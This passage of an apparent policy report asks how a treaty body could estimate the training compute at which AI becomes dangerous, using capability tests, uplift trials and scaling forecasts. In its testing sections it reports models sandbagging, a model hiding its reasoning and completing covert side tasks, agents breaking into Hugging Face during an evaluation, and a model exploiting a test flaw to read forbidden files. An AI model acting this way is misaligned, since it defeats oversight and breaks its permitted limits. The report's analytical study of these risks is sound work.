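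When Barrett counted only asteroids and comets, tracking them reduced risk about twenty times as much per dollar as stockpiling food, and perfect information was worth $400 million. When he added nuclear war, stockpiling food became the better choice on average, but there was a 20% chance that tracking was better, and perfect information was worth $2 billion. So the value of research into one danger can depend on which other dangers the same budget has to cover.

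Barrett calculated these figures differently from the usual EVPI, which requires putting a dollar value on a global catastrophe. Published estimates of that value ranged from $10 billion to infinity, so he compared options by how much risk they remove per dollar. He then asked how much research could cost before researching first and then acting was no more cost-effective than acting straight away.

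Suppose, with invented figures, that the best option today costs $10 billion and removes two units of risk, and that we expect research to lead to an option that costs the same and removes three. It would be worth spending up to $5 billion on the research, because the total would then be $15 billion for three units, which is the same $5 billion per unit as today's best option.

Barrett's formula can also give research a positive value when the research doesn't change which option is best. In the case with only asteroids and comets, tracking had a 99.9% chance of being the better measure, so research would hardly ever have changed the choice. The $400 million is therefore hard to compare with the 13 in the compute example, which comes entirely from choosing better caps.

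Barrett's method would not solve the pricing problem for a compute cap either. The two measures he compares both reduce the chance of catastrophe, so the price of a catastrophe cancels out. But raising a cap increases that chance in return for other benefits, such as new medicines or cheaper software. To judge whether the trade is worthwhile, the body has to say how much added risk it would accept for those benefits.

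### Putting a price on extinction

Economists usually start from the value that governments place on preventing a death. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses $10 million, a typical figure for US agencies. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. His baseline leaves out future generations, but he still finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios he considers.

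With US GDP at about $85,000 a head, $10 million is about 118 years of output per person. If a cap above the onset meant certain extinction, the example's loss of a hundred times the benefit would imply that the higher cap was worth a little over one year's GDP in total. That might be reasonable if larger models would raise output by about 10% for more than a decade. If they would add only 1% of one year's GDP, the loss would be nearly 12,000 times the benefit, and at nine-to-one odds of safety the tolerable false-reassurance rate would be below 0.08%.

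So the benefits of larger models matter as much as the value placed on avoiding extinction, and people disagree widely about both. Larger models might also save lives, and Jones notes that in his earlier work fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI reduced mortality. Crossing the danger point would also not necessarily cause extinction. If it had only a one-in-ten chance of doing so and caused no other harm, the expected loss would be a tenth as large, and the body could tolerate ten times the false-reassurance rate.

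The $10 million figure is a stretch here, because governments use it for small risks to individuals and it may not make sense when everyone might die at once. Counting future generations could make the loss enormously larger. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that counting them this way would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today, so democratic governments can't base their policy on it. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

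An infinite loss would make the calculation useless, because no test with any chance of false reassurance could justify a higher cap. In the example, the body could still stay at 10^24, which is safe by assumption. But in reality there is some chance that danger begins below any given cap, so an infinite loss would rule out every cap above zero.

A body might prefer to choose a tolerable level of risk directly, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes as ideal in theory. But that choice also implies a ratio of loss to benefit. A body that would raise the cap if and only if the chance of danger fell below 1% is acting as if the loss were 99 times the benefit. At a tolerance of 0.1%, the ratio is 999.

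### Applying the calculation to a compute cap

No published study appears to have calculated the value of information for a training-compute cap. *Taking control* (2023), for example, recommends an initial ban above 10^24 FLOP and leaves an international body to update it. It bases the number on how capable AI systems already were, how soon experts expected human-level AI, and how quickly algorithms were improving. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests using broad capability tests to recalibrate a compute threshold over time.

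The closest work may be *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), which models what tests reveal as AI systems become more dangerous. It treats a test result as a lower bound on what the most advanced systems can do, since the test may fail to bring out some of a system's abilities. It argues that information about future dangers is very valuable and that developers invest little in getting it. The compute example supports that argument only for tests reliable enough to change the cap.

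In a first calculation for a real cap, analysts could treat the loss from extinction as an unknown and report how large it could be, relative to the benefit of a higher cap, before a test stopped being worth anything. With nine-to-one odds that the higher cap is safe, a test that misses the danger 5% of the time has some value as long as the loss is less than 180 times the benefit. Cutting the miss rate to 1% would raise that limit to 900 times. Negotiators who could never agree on the size of the loss might still agree on whether it is above or below such a limit.

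## What tests of finished models reveal

Developers and outside evaluators test new AI models for dangerous capabilities, usually before release. The results are also evidence about onset compute, though nobody designed the tests to find it. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP carries out the dangerous task in a realistic test, onset compute is at most 10^25 FLOP, given the methods its developer used. It could be far lower, since a model trained with much less compute might also have succeeded.

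A test that doesn't find a capability shows much less. The testers had limited tools and time, so they may have missed a capability the model has. Even if the model lacks it, another developer might have produced it from the same compute with better data or training methods.

A treaty body also needs to know how much compute went into a model to place its test result on the scale. Leading developers usually keep that figure private, though there are exceptions among openly released models. MIRI puts DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. If a convincing test showed that either model poses a grave danger, onset compute would be at most five times MIRI's proposed limit, and perhaps below it.

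### How often tests miss a danger

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* gives a way to calculate a false-reassurance rate. It places all dangers on a single scale of severity, y, and orders the tests by the severity they can detect. The tests' sensitivity, r(y), is the rate at which they detect danger of severity y. Testers estimate a model's severity, ŷ, as the highest severity at which any test succeeds. Tests for anything beyond the model's true severity, y_t, always fail, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

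To find the chance that the estimate is no higher than some level ŷ, divide the stretch between ŷ and the true level into thin slices. In a slice of width du at severity u, the tests detect danger with probability r(u) du and miss it with probability 1 − r(u) du. The estimate stays at or below ŷ only if the tests miss in every slice. Multiplying these probabilities together gives, as the slices get thinner,

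F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du)

where the integral runs from ŷ up to y_t. If the sensitivity is constant, the integral is simply the rate times the distance.

Suppose the rate is 2 per unit of danger, and a model is half a unit past the threshold that matters for policy. The chance that the tests miss this is exp(−2 × 0.5), or 37%. In the earlier example of a cap at 10^26 FLOP, a test was worthless once its false-reassurance rate reached 9%, so these tests would be far too weak. A clean result would reduce the chance of danger from 10% to about 4%, which would not be enough to change the cap.

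The next table gives the chance of missing the danger at other distances and rates.

| Distance past the threshold | Rate of 0.5 | Rate of 2 | Rate of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 units | 88% | 61% | 29% |
| 0.5 units | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| 1 unit | 61% | 14% | 0.7% |
| 2 units | 37% | 2% | under 0.01% |

How often a set of tests wrongly clears a dangerous model depends on how far the model is past the danger threshold. Models just past the threshold are the hardest to catch, and a developer who increases compute in small steps will produce one of those first.

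This suggests testing models larger than the cap under consideration. Suppose, using an invented exchange rate, that each tenfold increase in training compute adds one unit of danger. If danger begins at 10^25 FLOP, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is one unit past the threshold, and tests with a rate of 2 miss the danger 14% of the time. A clean result on that model could not justify a cap of 10^26 FLOP. A model trained with 10^26.5 FLOP is one and a half units past the threshold, so the same tests miss the danger only 5% of the time, and in the earlier example they would be worth 4.

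The formula assumes that failing the harder tests does not change a model's chance of passing the easier ones. In practice, a single problem, such as poor prompting, can spoil all the tests at once. If the chance of such a problem is 10%, the tests will miss the danger at least 10% of the time, however many are run.

No one knows the real sensitivity rates either. The paper looked at evaluations by Apollo Research and METR, two organisations that test AI models, but found it hard to infer the rates from them. Real tests can also give false positives, which the formula leaves out.

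### Bias, delay and where to invest

Even with good tests, the estimate lags behind the true level of danger. At a constant rate k, the gap starts small and widens until it settles at about 1/k on average, which is half a unit at a rate of 2. Tracking danger therefore looks easier at first than it turns out to be.

The paper also calculates how late testers would notice that models had crossed a threshold. In its illustration, danger is measured on a scale from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and danger rises by one unit per period. The more sensitive set of tests detects the crossing after half a period on average. A set a quarter as sensitive takes one and a half periods, and it never detects the crossing in just under one case in ten.

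Gaps in coverage do more damage. Sensitivity might drop to 0.1 above level 6 if nobody had built tests for greater dangers. In that case, the weaker set of tests misses the crossing altogether 40% of the time and the stronger set about 10%. If the threshold is well inside the poorly tested range, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

Testers with a limited budget have to choose which part of the scale to test. If they test only for dangers close to the current estimate, their errors build up, because an estimate that is too low leads them to build the next tests in the wrong place. If they test only around a distant threshold, they can't see models approaching it and may cut their budget just when they need more. The paper recommends balancing the two. It also recommends starting early, because testers who start late have to build the same tests faster and know less about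 the trend.

A treaty body has more reason than a developer to favour the threshold, because its decision depends on whether a specified danger is present at a given amount of compute. It needs the trend mainly to know when to reassess.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Bringing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and testers rarely know how far they have succeeded. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that this limits every test based on observed behaviour. Success on a test proves that a model has at least that much ability, but no number of failures sets an upper limit, because more training, better prompting or better scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) might let it succeed.

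In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. With new scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Taking the first score as a sign of safety would have been a serious mistake.

Barnett and Thiergart are more hopeful about tests for misuse by people. These tests only need to find what an attacker could get a model to do. Testers have an advantage over attackers because they can use versions without safety training and can fine-tune a model (train it further) on the dangerous task. They keep this advantage only as long as the developer keeps the model's parameters secret, and they are more likely to outdo amateurs than governments. Comparing testers with attackers doesn't help when a model acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no person has found. Testers can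 also overlook dangers that nobody has thought of.

Barnett and Thiergart are right that tests can't set an upper bound on a model's abilities if the bound has to be certain. A compute cap can rise on weaker evidence, as long as the false-reassurance rate is low enough. Their argument still matters because nobody can currently show that the rate is below 9%, or any other figure. Researchers could begin to estimate the rate by training models to hide a known ability and counting how often testers recover it. Barnett and Thiergart accept that fine-tuning may bring out hidden abilities when people have good examples to train on. Fine-tuning would help little with an ability that goes beyond what people know.

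### How developers decide that a model is below a threshold

Since 2024, models have become too capable for many of the tests, and developers have come to rely more on judgement. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains its judgements in system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. According to the *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help with biological weapons, so it released the model with stricter safeguards.

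Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons.

Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a test of virology knowledge, on which experts averaged 0.22. It also passed Anthropic's mark for notable capability on two longer virology tasks. It did poorly on a fourth test, but Anthropic doubts that that test reflects what would work in a laboratory. The company finds it hard to say with full confidence whether the model crosses the lower threshold, and "conservatively" treats it as if it does.

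Failing to rule out a danger is a reasonable basis for choosing safeguards, but it doesn't show that the danger is real. A developer might be unable to rule out a danger whether its chance of being real is 10% or 90%, and those two chances should affect a cap very differently. Anthropic also notes that once the right safeguards are in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold, but that would still be the important question for a treaty body.

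Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below the higher threshold, although the automated tests alone would not have shown this. In one test, on designing RNA sequences, the model matched the best of 57 human participants. Anthropic based its conclusion mostly on the judgement of experts who worked with the model. They found that it rarely came up with new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only a specialist would catch. No expert rated its help as equal to that of a world-leading specialist.

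This is better evidence than a failure alone, because it shows what the model lacks. But, as usual, imperfect elicitation may have understated the model's abilities. Anthropic found that better prompting and tools partly corrected the weaknesses, though gaps in ideas and knowledge persisted. The experts also generally used an earlier version without safety training, in which some of the weaknesses may have been worse. In June, Anthropic had called the same conclusion about Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

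A separate threshold covers AI that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of the automated tests for this threshold, so Anthropic did not run those tests on Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on measures of its own rate of progress and on its staff's daily use of the model, which did not seem close to replacing them. Anthropic also has a newer test in which models diagnose real engineering problems from its past. It expects a model that could replace its research staff to score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored less.

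METR examined Mythos 5.1 separately. It had access to the model for ten working days, saw its scores on 212 benchmarks and interviewed an Anthropic researcher. METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 was probably more capable than any public model but still below expert level on work that needs judgement. It thought the model was likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

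Some of these judgements depend on earlier ones. Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 5 was below the AI research threshold because it did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. In July, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as comparable to Mythos 5 in AI research and not close to replacing its staff. If Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5, it may well have been wrong about the other two, so these judgements are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones.

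The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that such decisions rest on "vibes". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the next model, Mythos 5.2, was below the higher biological threshold, but wanted to know what score would have put it above. He also doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance, and disputed Anthropic's judgement on AI research, citing a METR estimate that AI was speeding up the company's research about 1.9-fold. In February, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, he had supported releasing that model but warned that the process behind such decisions was breaking down.

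The complaint about missing scores would be even more serious for a cap on training compute, since the value of a test depends on which results would change the cap. According to *Section 2*, a summary of an earlier system card, Anthropic's policy since February 2026 puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall risk. That may suit a company choosing safeguards, but estimating how much training compute makes AI dangerous requires a definite threshold for danger.

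### Models that may recognise a test

A model might detect that it is being tested and do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. More tests wouldn't fix this, because they could all fail in the same way. The most capable models would probably be the best at sandbagging.

To detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, developers test versions of the model without safety training, read the model's written reasoning, check whether it thinks about how someone will grade its work, and study its internal activity. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored staff's use of Mythos 5.1. The version without safety training sometimes refused or underperformed on a small share of hazardous biology tasks, but Anthropic did not think this significantly affected its conclusions.

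Yet Mythos 5.1 was also among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. These abilities also make the lack of detected sandbagging a little less reassuring than it would be for an earlier model.

### Incidents as evidence

What models do outside the intended limits of a test is also evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An incident like this shows that onset compute for the ability involved is no higher than the training compute of the model responsible, regardless of how realistic the task was or how skilled the testers were.

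Incidents can also weaken confidence in earlier assessments. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It cited recent disclosures about models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations, although it believed its own arguments probably still supported a lower rating. In a later, smaller incident during outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the severity as low.

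A lack of incidents is much weaker evidence, because safeguards may have blocked any attempts, or nobody may have tried. A model's ability to cause a catastrophe could also go unnoticed until one happens.

### Which improvement would be worth most

Testers could improve elicitation, build more sensitive tests around the threshold, or test models across a wider range of training compute. The example of a cap at 10^26 FLOP shows how these improvements combine. It again assumes that danger may begin at 10^25 FLOP and that one unit of danger equals one power of ten. Testers start with a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, tests with a sensitivity of 2, and a 10% chance of a shared failure. Better elicitation reduces that chance to 2%, better tests raise the sensitivity to 4, and a larger model is trained with 10^26.5 FLOP.

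| Change | Chance of missing the danger | Value of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 0 |
| Better elicitation | 15% | 0 |
| Better tests | 12% | 0 |
| Larger model | 14% | 0 |
| Better tests and larger model | 10% | 0 |
| Better elicitation and larger model | 7% | 2.1 |
| Better elicitation and better tests | 4% | 5.2 |
| All three | 2% | 6.8 |

No single improvement has any value in this example, and every combination that works includes better elicitation. This is because the 10% chance of a shared failure alone exceeds the 9% the body can tolerate. If that chance started at 3%, either better tests or a larger model would be enough.

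Nobody has measured the real figure, but the results with GPT-4 Turbo and the possibility of sandbagging suggest that 10% is not especially pessimistic. Stronger elicitation therefore looks like the best investment, along with a way to measure how often it fails. More sensitive tests are needed most urgently for AI research, where many of the old tests are now too easy for models.

Testing models of different sizes would probably cost less, since many of the models already exist. The most useful set would be models trained by similar methods with, say, 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, all tested with equal effort. The smallest model to show the capability would set the tightest upper limit on onset compute. If the larger models didn't show it, that would be the best reason to raise the cap.

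Developers have little reason of their own to test smaller models thoroughly. Anthropic may skip its most demanding investigations, such as trials with human participants, for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment of the risk. But if one of those smaller models turned out to be dangerous, a treaty body would have to lower its estimate of how much training compute makes AI dangerous, and probably the compute cap as well.

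## What uplift trials reveal

An uplift trial compares what people achieve on a task with a model's help and what similar people achieve without it. The result is a closer measure of real danger than a benchmark score, because a model's advice on making a weapon is only dangerous if someone can use it. A novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer, and some laboratory skills are hard to learn from text.

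A trial is only a single noisy piece of evidence about onset compute, though. It shows how much certain models helped one group of people with one set of tasks. A trial with novices doesn't show what the same models could do for trained virologists, or how much a model trained with ten times the compute would help novices.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend comparing three groups: people working without AI, the AI working alone, and people working with AI. They measure uplift as a ratio, the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it. Most of the earlier trials they list were small. OpenAI had 25 people in each group, and two of Anthropic's studies had 10 and 8. Anthropic found a ratio of 2.5 for Claude Opus 4, but the task was to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons, which is far short of making a weapon.

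### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported what was then the largest public trial of novices in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that model the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions, and nobody taught them how to do the tasks.

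The researchers gave 77 randomly chosen participants the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI completed all three, compared with five people without it.

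| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| Estimate for a typical task, pooling all the data | | | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

Only one difference in observed success rates was statistically significant, the one among regular attenders. But people with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached each step for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The pooled analysis, which the team designed after seeing how few people finished, gave an 86% probability that AI raised success on a typical task.

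The small effect is surprising because the best models of the time already beat experts on some biology benchmarks. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may have struggled to get good answers out of the models or to recognise bad ones. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

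### Why the result narrows the estimate so little

The power of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. To detect a rise in the completion rate from p₁ to p₂, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual standard of statistical significance, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%. The formula gives about 430 people in each group for a rise from 5% to 10%, but only about 80 for a rise from 20% to 40%, which is also a doubling.

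Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a difference that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. The tasks turned out to be much harder. At the completion rate observed without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

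If doubled odds would be dangerous, this trial had a 64% chance of missing an effect of that size. A treaty body that put the chance of such an effect at 10% before the trial should still put it at about 7% after the null result.

Even the usual standard of 80% power is too low. In the earlier example of a cap at 10^26 FLOP, a test that missed the danger more than 9% of the time was worth nothing, and a trial with 80% power misses it 20% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least 95% power. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% with that power takes about 715 people per group. In the example, such a trial would be worth about 3.8 before subtracting its cost.

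Vaccaro and colleagues also argue that missing real uplift is worse than raising a false alarm. A body that agreed could accept weaker evidence of danger. If it tolerated a 20% chance of a false alarm, about 340 people per group would give the same 95% power. The trial would then be worth 2.2, because it would clear fewer of the safe cases.

Turning a trial's result into an estimate of onset compute requires more assumptions. Suppose that the models took 10^25 FLOP to train, that danger begins when AI doubles the completion rate, and that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the uplift ratio by 1.4. The main outcome would then put the onset at about 10^27.8 FLOP, with a 95% range from 10^24.2 to 10^31.3. That range covers seven powers of ten, more than the earlier illustrative distribution with a width of 1.5. It also extends below 10^25, so the models in the trial could already have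 been past the danger point, and the result would hardly justify a higher cap. In reality, the participants used a mix of models, and the developers have not disclosed the training compute for most of them.

The conclusion depends heavily on how much uplift counts as dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that might matter for safety. The trial's interval ends at 2.62, which is good evidence against a fivefold increase. With that threshold and the same assumptions, the range for onset compute would start at 10^26.9 instead of 10^24.2. A body should choose what level of uplift it considers dangerous before the trial, then check whether the results rule it out. Statisticians call this equivalence testing, and it is much more informative than reporting "no significant difference".

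Finer measures of progress can also provide more information from the same number of people. On a logarithmic scale, the interval for the pooled estimate is about half as wide as the one for the main outcome. But the pooled estimate describes success on a typical task, and someone who completes one task may still be unable to complete the whole sequence.

A larger trial would not remove every source of error. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and materials, and they split the work into separate tasks, which made it easier than a real attempt would be. But their participants had only four hours of training in using AI and could work only during the sessions. A determined attacker could have more time, more skill and newer tools. The team warns against using its results as an estimate of the worst case.

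### Trials with experts

Experts may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask better questions and spot mistakes. But in a trial in early 2025, METR randomly chose the tasks on which experienced programmers could use AI, and found that AI made them about 20% slower. The programmers thought it had made them about 20% faster.

A trial can become less reliable because the tool it tests has become more useful. METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but METR (2026) reported in February that many more developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Losing them probably made the measured speed-up too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part.

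It is hard to run an uplift trial that measures how much AI speeds up AI research, the capability most relevant to a halt. If AI greatly speeds up that research, other dangerous capabilities could arrive before anyone is ready for them. A trial would need leading researchers to work without AI for long enough to show the difference, and few companies would agree to that.

Staff surveys are a poor substitute for uplift trials. METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the framing was a problem, and earlier research had shown that people judge their own speed-up poorly.

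### More code and faster research

Another approach is to count what people produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026), of METR, worked out what such a figure might mean for research.

Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped with nothing else. Under a standard economic model, a researcher's output then grows as the square root of the amount of code, so eight times the code gives about 2.8 times the output. Research also needs compute for experiments. In a model that Kwa borrowed from Ryan Greenblatt, overall progress grows with research labour raised to the power 0.55, so 2.8 times the research output speeds up progress only about 1.8-fold.

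The result depends on the extra code being useful. Kwa notes that AI may write more lines to do the same job, and that people may be producing code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. A rough correction for longer code alone would cut the 2.8 to about 2.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), economists from MIT and the Wharton School, studied 100,000 developers and found that most of a similar increase in code did not turn into finished software. Huxiu's *到处都是AI，到底生产力在哪儿* (2026), a Chinese article about the study, reports that coding agents that work alongside a developer increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests (proposed changes to a program) by 65%, and software releases by only 20%. App stores received more new apps, but total use of newly released apps did not grow.

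If the useful output of Anthropic's researchers had also risen by only 20%, the same model would give an overall speed-up of about 1.1 instead of 1.8. So two organisations could report the same eightfold rise in code and still be on opposite sides of any sensible threshold for danger.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used data from 718 firms to identify a likely reason for the gap. When firms adopted coding agents, code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, so human reviewers became a bottleneck. Research code may need less checking than a commercial product, and releases vary in how much they contain. The 20% figure is therefore probably not a good estimate for an AI company, but it shows that a measure of activity can be a poor guide to results.

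### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

METR tried to measure results more directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to assess whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before.

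Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check these judgements.

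Epoch AI found that progress on its own index had already sped up by about 90% in April 2024, near the start of METR's comparison period. So recent progress would probably look even faster if it were measured against earlier years.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's figure of 80%. Developers use compute to test research ideas as well as to train models. If AI made its researchers more productive, Anthropic would have good reason to give them more compute for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, doubling both research labour and research compute doubles progress, and the compute accounts for 45% of that increase on a logarithmic scale. The other 55% would include the contribution of any extra staff as well as AI's. Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

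Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, the company had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was only about that model.

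Anthropic's estimates had been close to the twofold threshold for months. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that report called a figure above two plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little.

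In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it with people still involved.

Both findings could be right. The companies may differ in how well they use AI. Google's finding also concerns the whole research process, and AI can automate parts of that process without speeding up the whole by much, as the software studies show. METR's main figure concerns benchmark scores on well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how far those reflect broader abilities. If Tadepalli is right, AI contributed less at Anthropic than METR estimated, which would narrow the gap between the two companies.

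Google's position may also be changing. In an interview published on 29 November, the company's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His remark is hard to reconcile with the October report, but it is a general comment and not a measurement.

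If a treaty body defined danger as a doubling of the pace of AI research and accepted METR's estimate, onset compute would be at or below the training compute of the models Anthropic was using, provided that AI caused enough of the increase. But the speed-up also depended on Anthropic's researchers and its compute for experiments, so the same model might speed up a small laboratory's research much less. For this danger, a cap on training compute might need to be combined with a limit on research compute, which Tadepalli's argument also supports.

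### Predicting uplift from benchmarks

Trials take long enough for the models to change. Hong and colleagues gave participants access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial finished, and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week, so the result reflects a changing mixture of models. The paper appeared six months after the trial ended. METR's assessment was much quicker, but Anthropic published the safety report on its next model only four days later.

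Vaccaro and colleagues propose using benchmarks to estimate uplift for models that haven't been through a trial. Researchers would run trials on several models and fit an equation that predicts uplift from benchmark scores. They could then estimate a new model's uplift in days, and keep human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift passes a set limit.

This could be especially useful for estimating onset compute, because testers can run benchmarks on models of many sizes and could then use the equation to predict how uplift grows with training compute. That prediction would replace the assumption in the example above that uplift grows 1.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. The body could then look for the amount of compute at which predicted uplift becomes dangerous.

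There are too few good trials to fit such an equation yet. The public ones used different tasks, and several reported no usable figures. Each result is also very uncertain, as the interval of 0.24 to 2.62 shows. The models in Hong and colleagues' trial came from developers whose best systems did very well on biology benchmarks but gave novices little measurable help. An equation fitted to such models could fail when people learn to use AI better, or when agents start doing more of the work.

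A treaty body could get better data by testing several models in one trial. It might use the three sizes suggested earlier for capability tests, from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, and compare them all with a single group that had no AI. At 715 people per group, the trial would need 2,860 people, almost nineteen times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. It would be expensive, but it would measure how uplift changes with compute. If the organisers kept the same three models throughout, new releases would not affect the result.

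## Forecasts from small training runs and from inside the model

Tests and trials examine existing models, but a cap limits which models people may train next, so evidence about those has to come from forecasts. Researchers can extrapolate from small training runs to larger ones, or look inside a model for signs that a capability is forming before it shows in the model's behaviour.

### From compute to loss

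The most dependable forecasts concern loss. The usual scaling law for a language model is

L = ε + a/N^α + b/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. Researchers fit the other letters to small runs. The first of them, ε, is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, the law also gives the lowest loss that a given amount of compute can buy.

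Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted the law to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and used it to predict the loss of a model with 268 million. If data grow in step with model size, the predicted model takes about 60 times as much compute as the largest fitted one, or 1.8 powers of ten more. The prediction was accurate only because the team had tried 256 combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, at each size. With 16 combinations, no scaling law was visible. For still larger models, forecasts based on different samples of runs diverged, because they depended mostly on ε, which is hard to estimate from small runs.

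### From loss to capability

A treaty body would then have to use the predicted loss to predict a dangerous capability. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them. On the rest, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. The setup mattered too. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, improved steadily in one study but rose and fell in another that offered fewer answer choices and differed in other ways.

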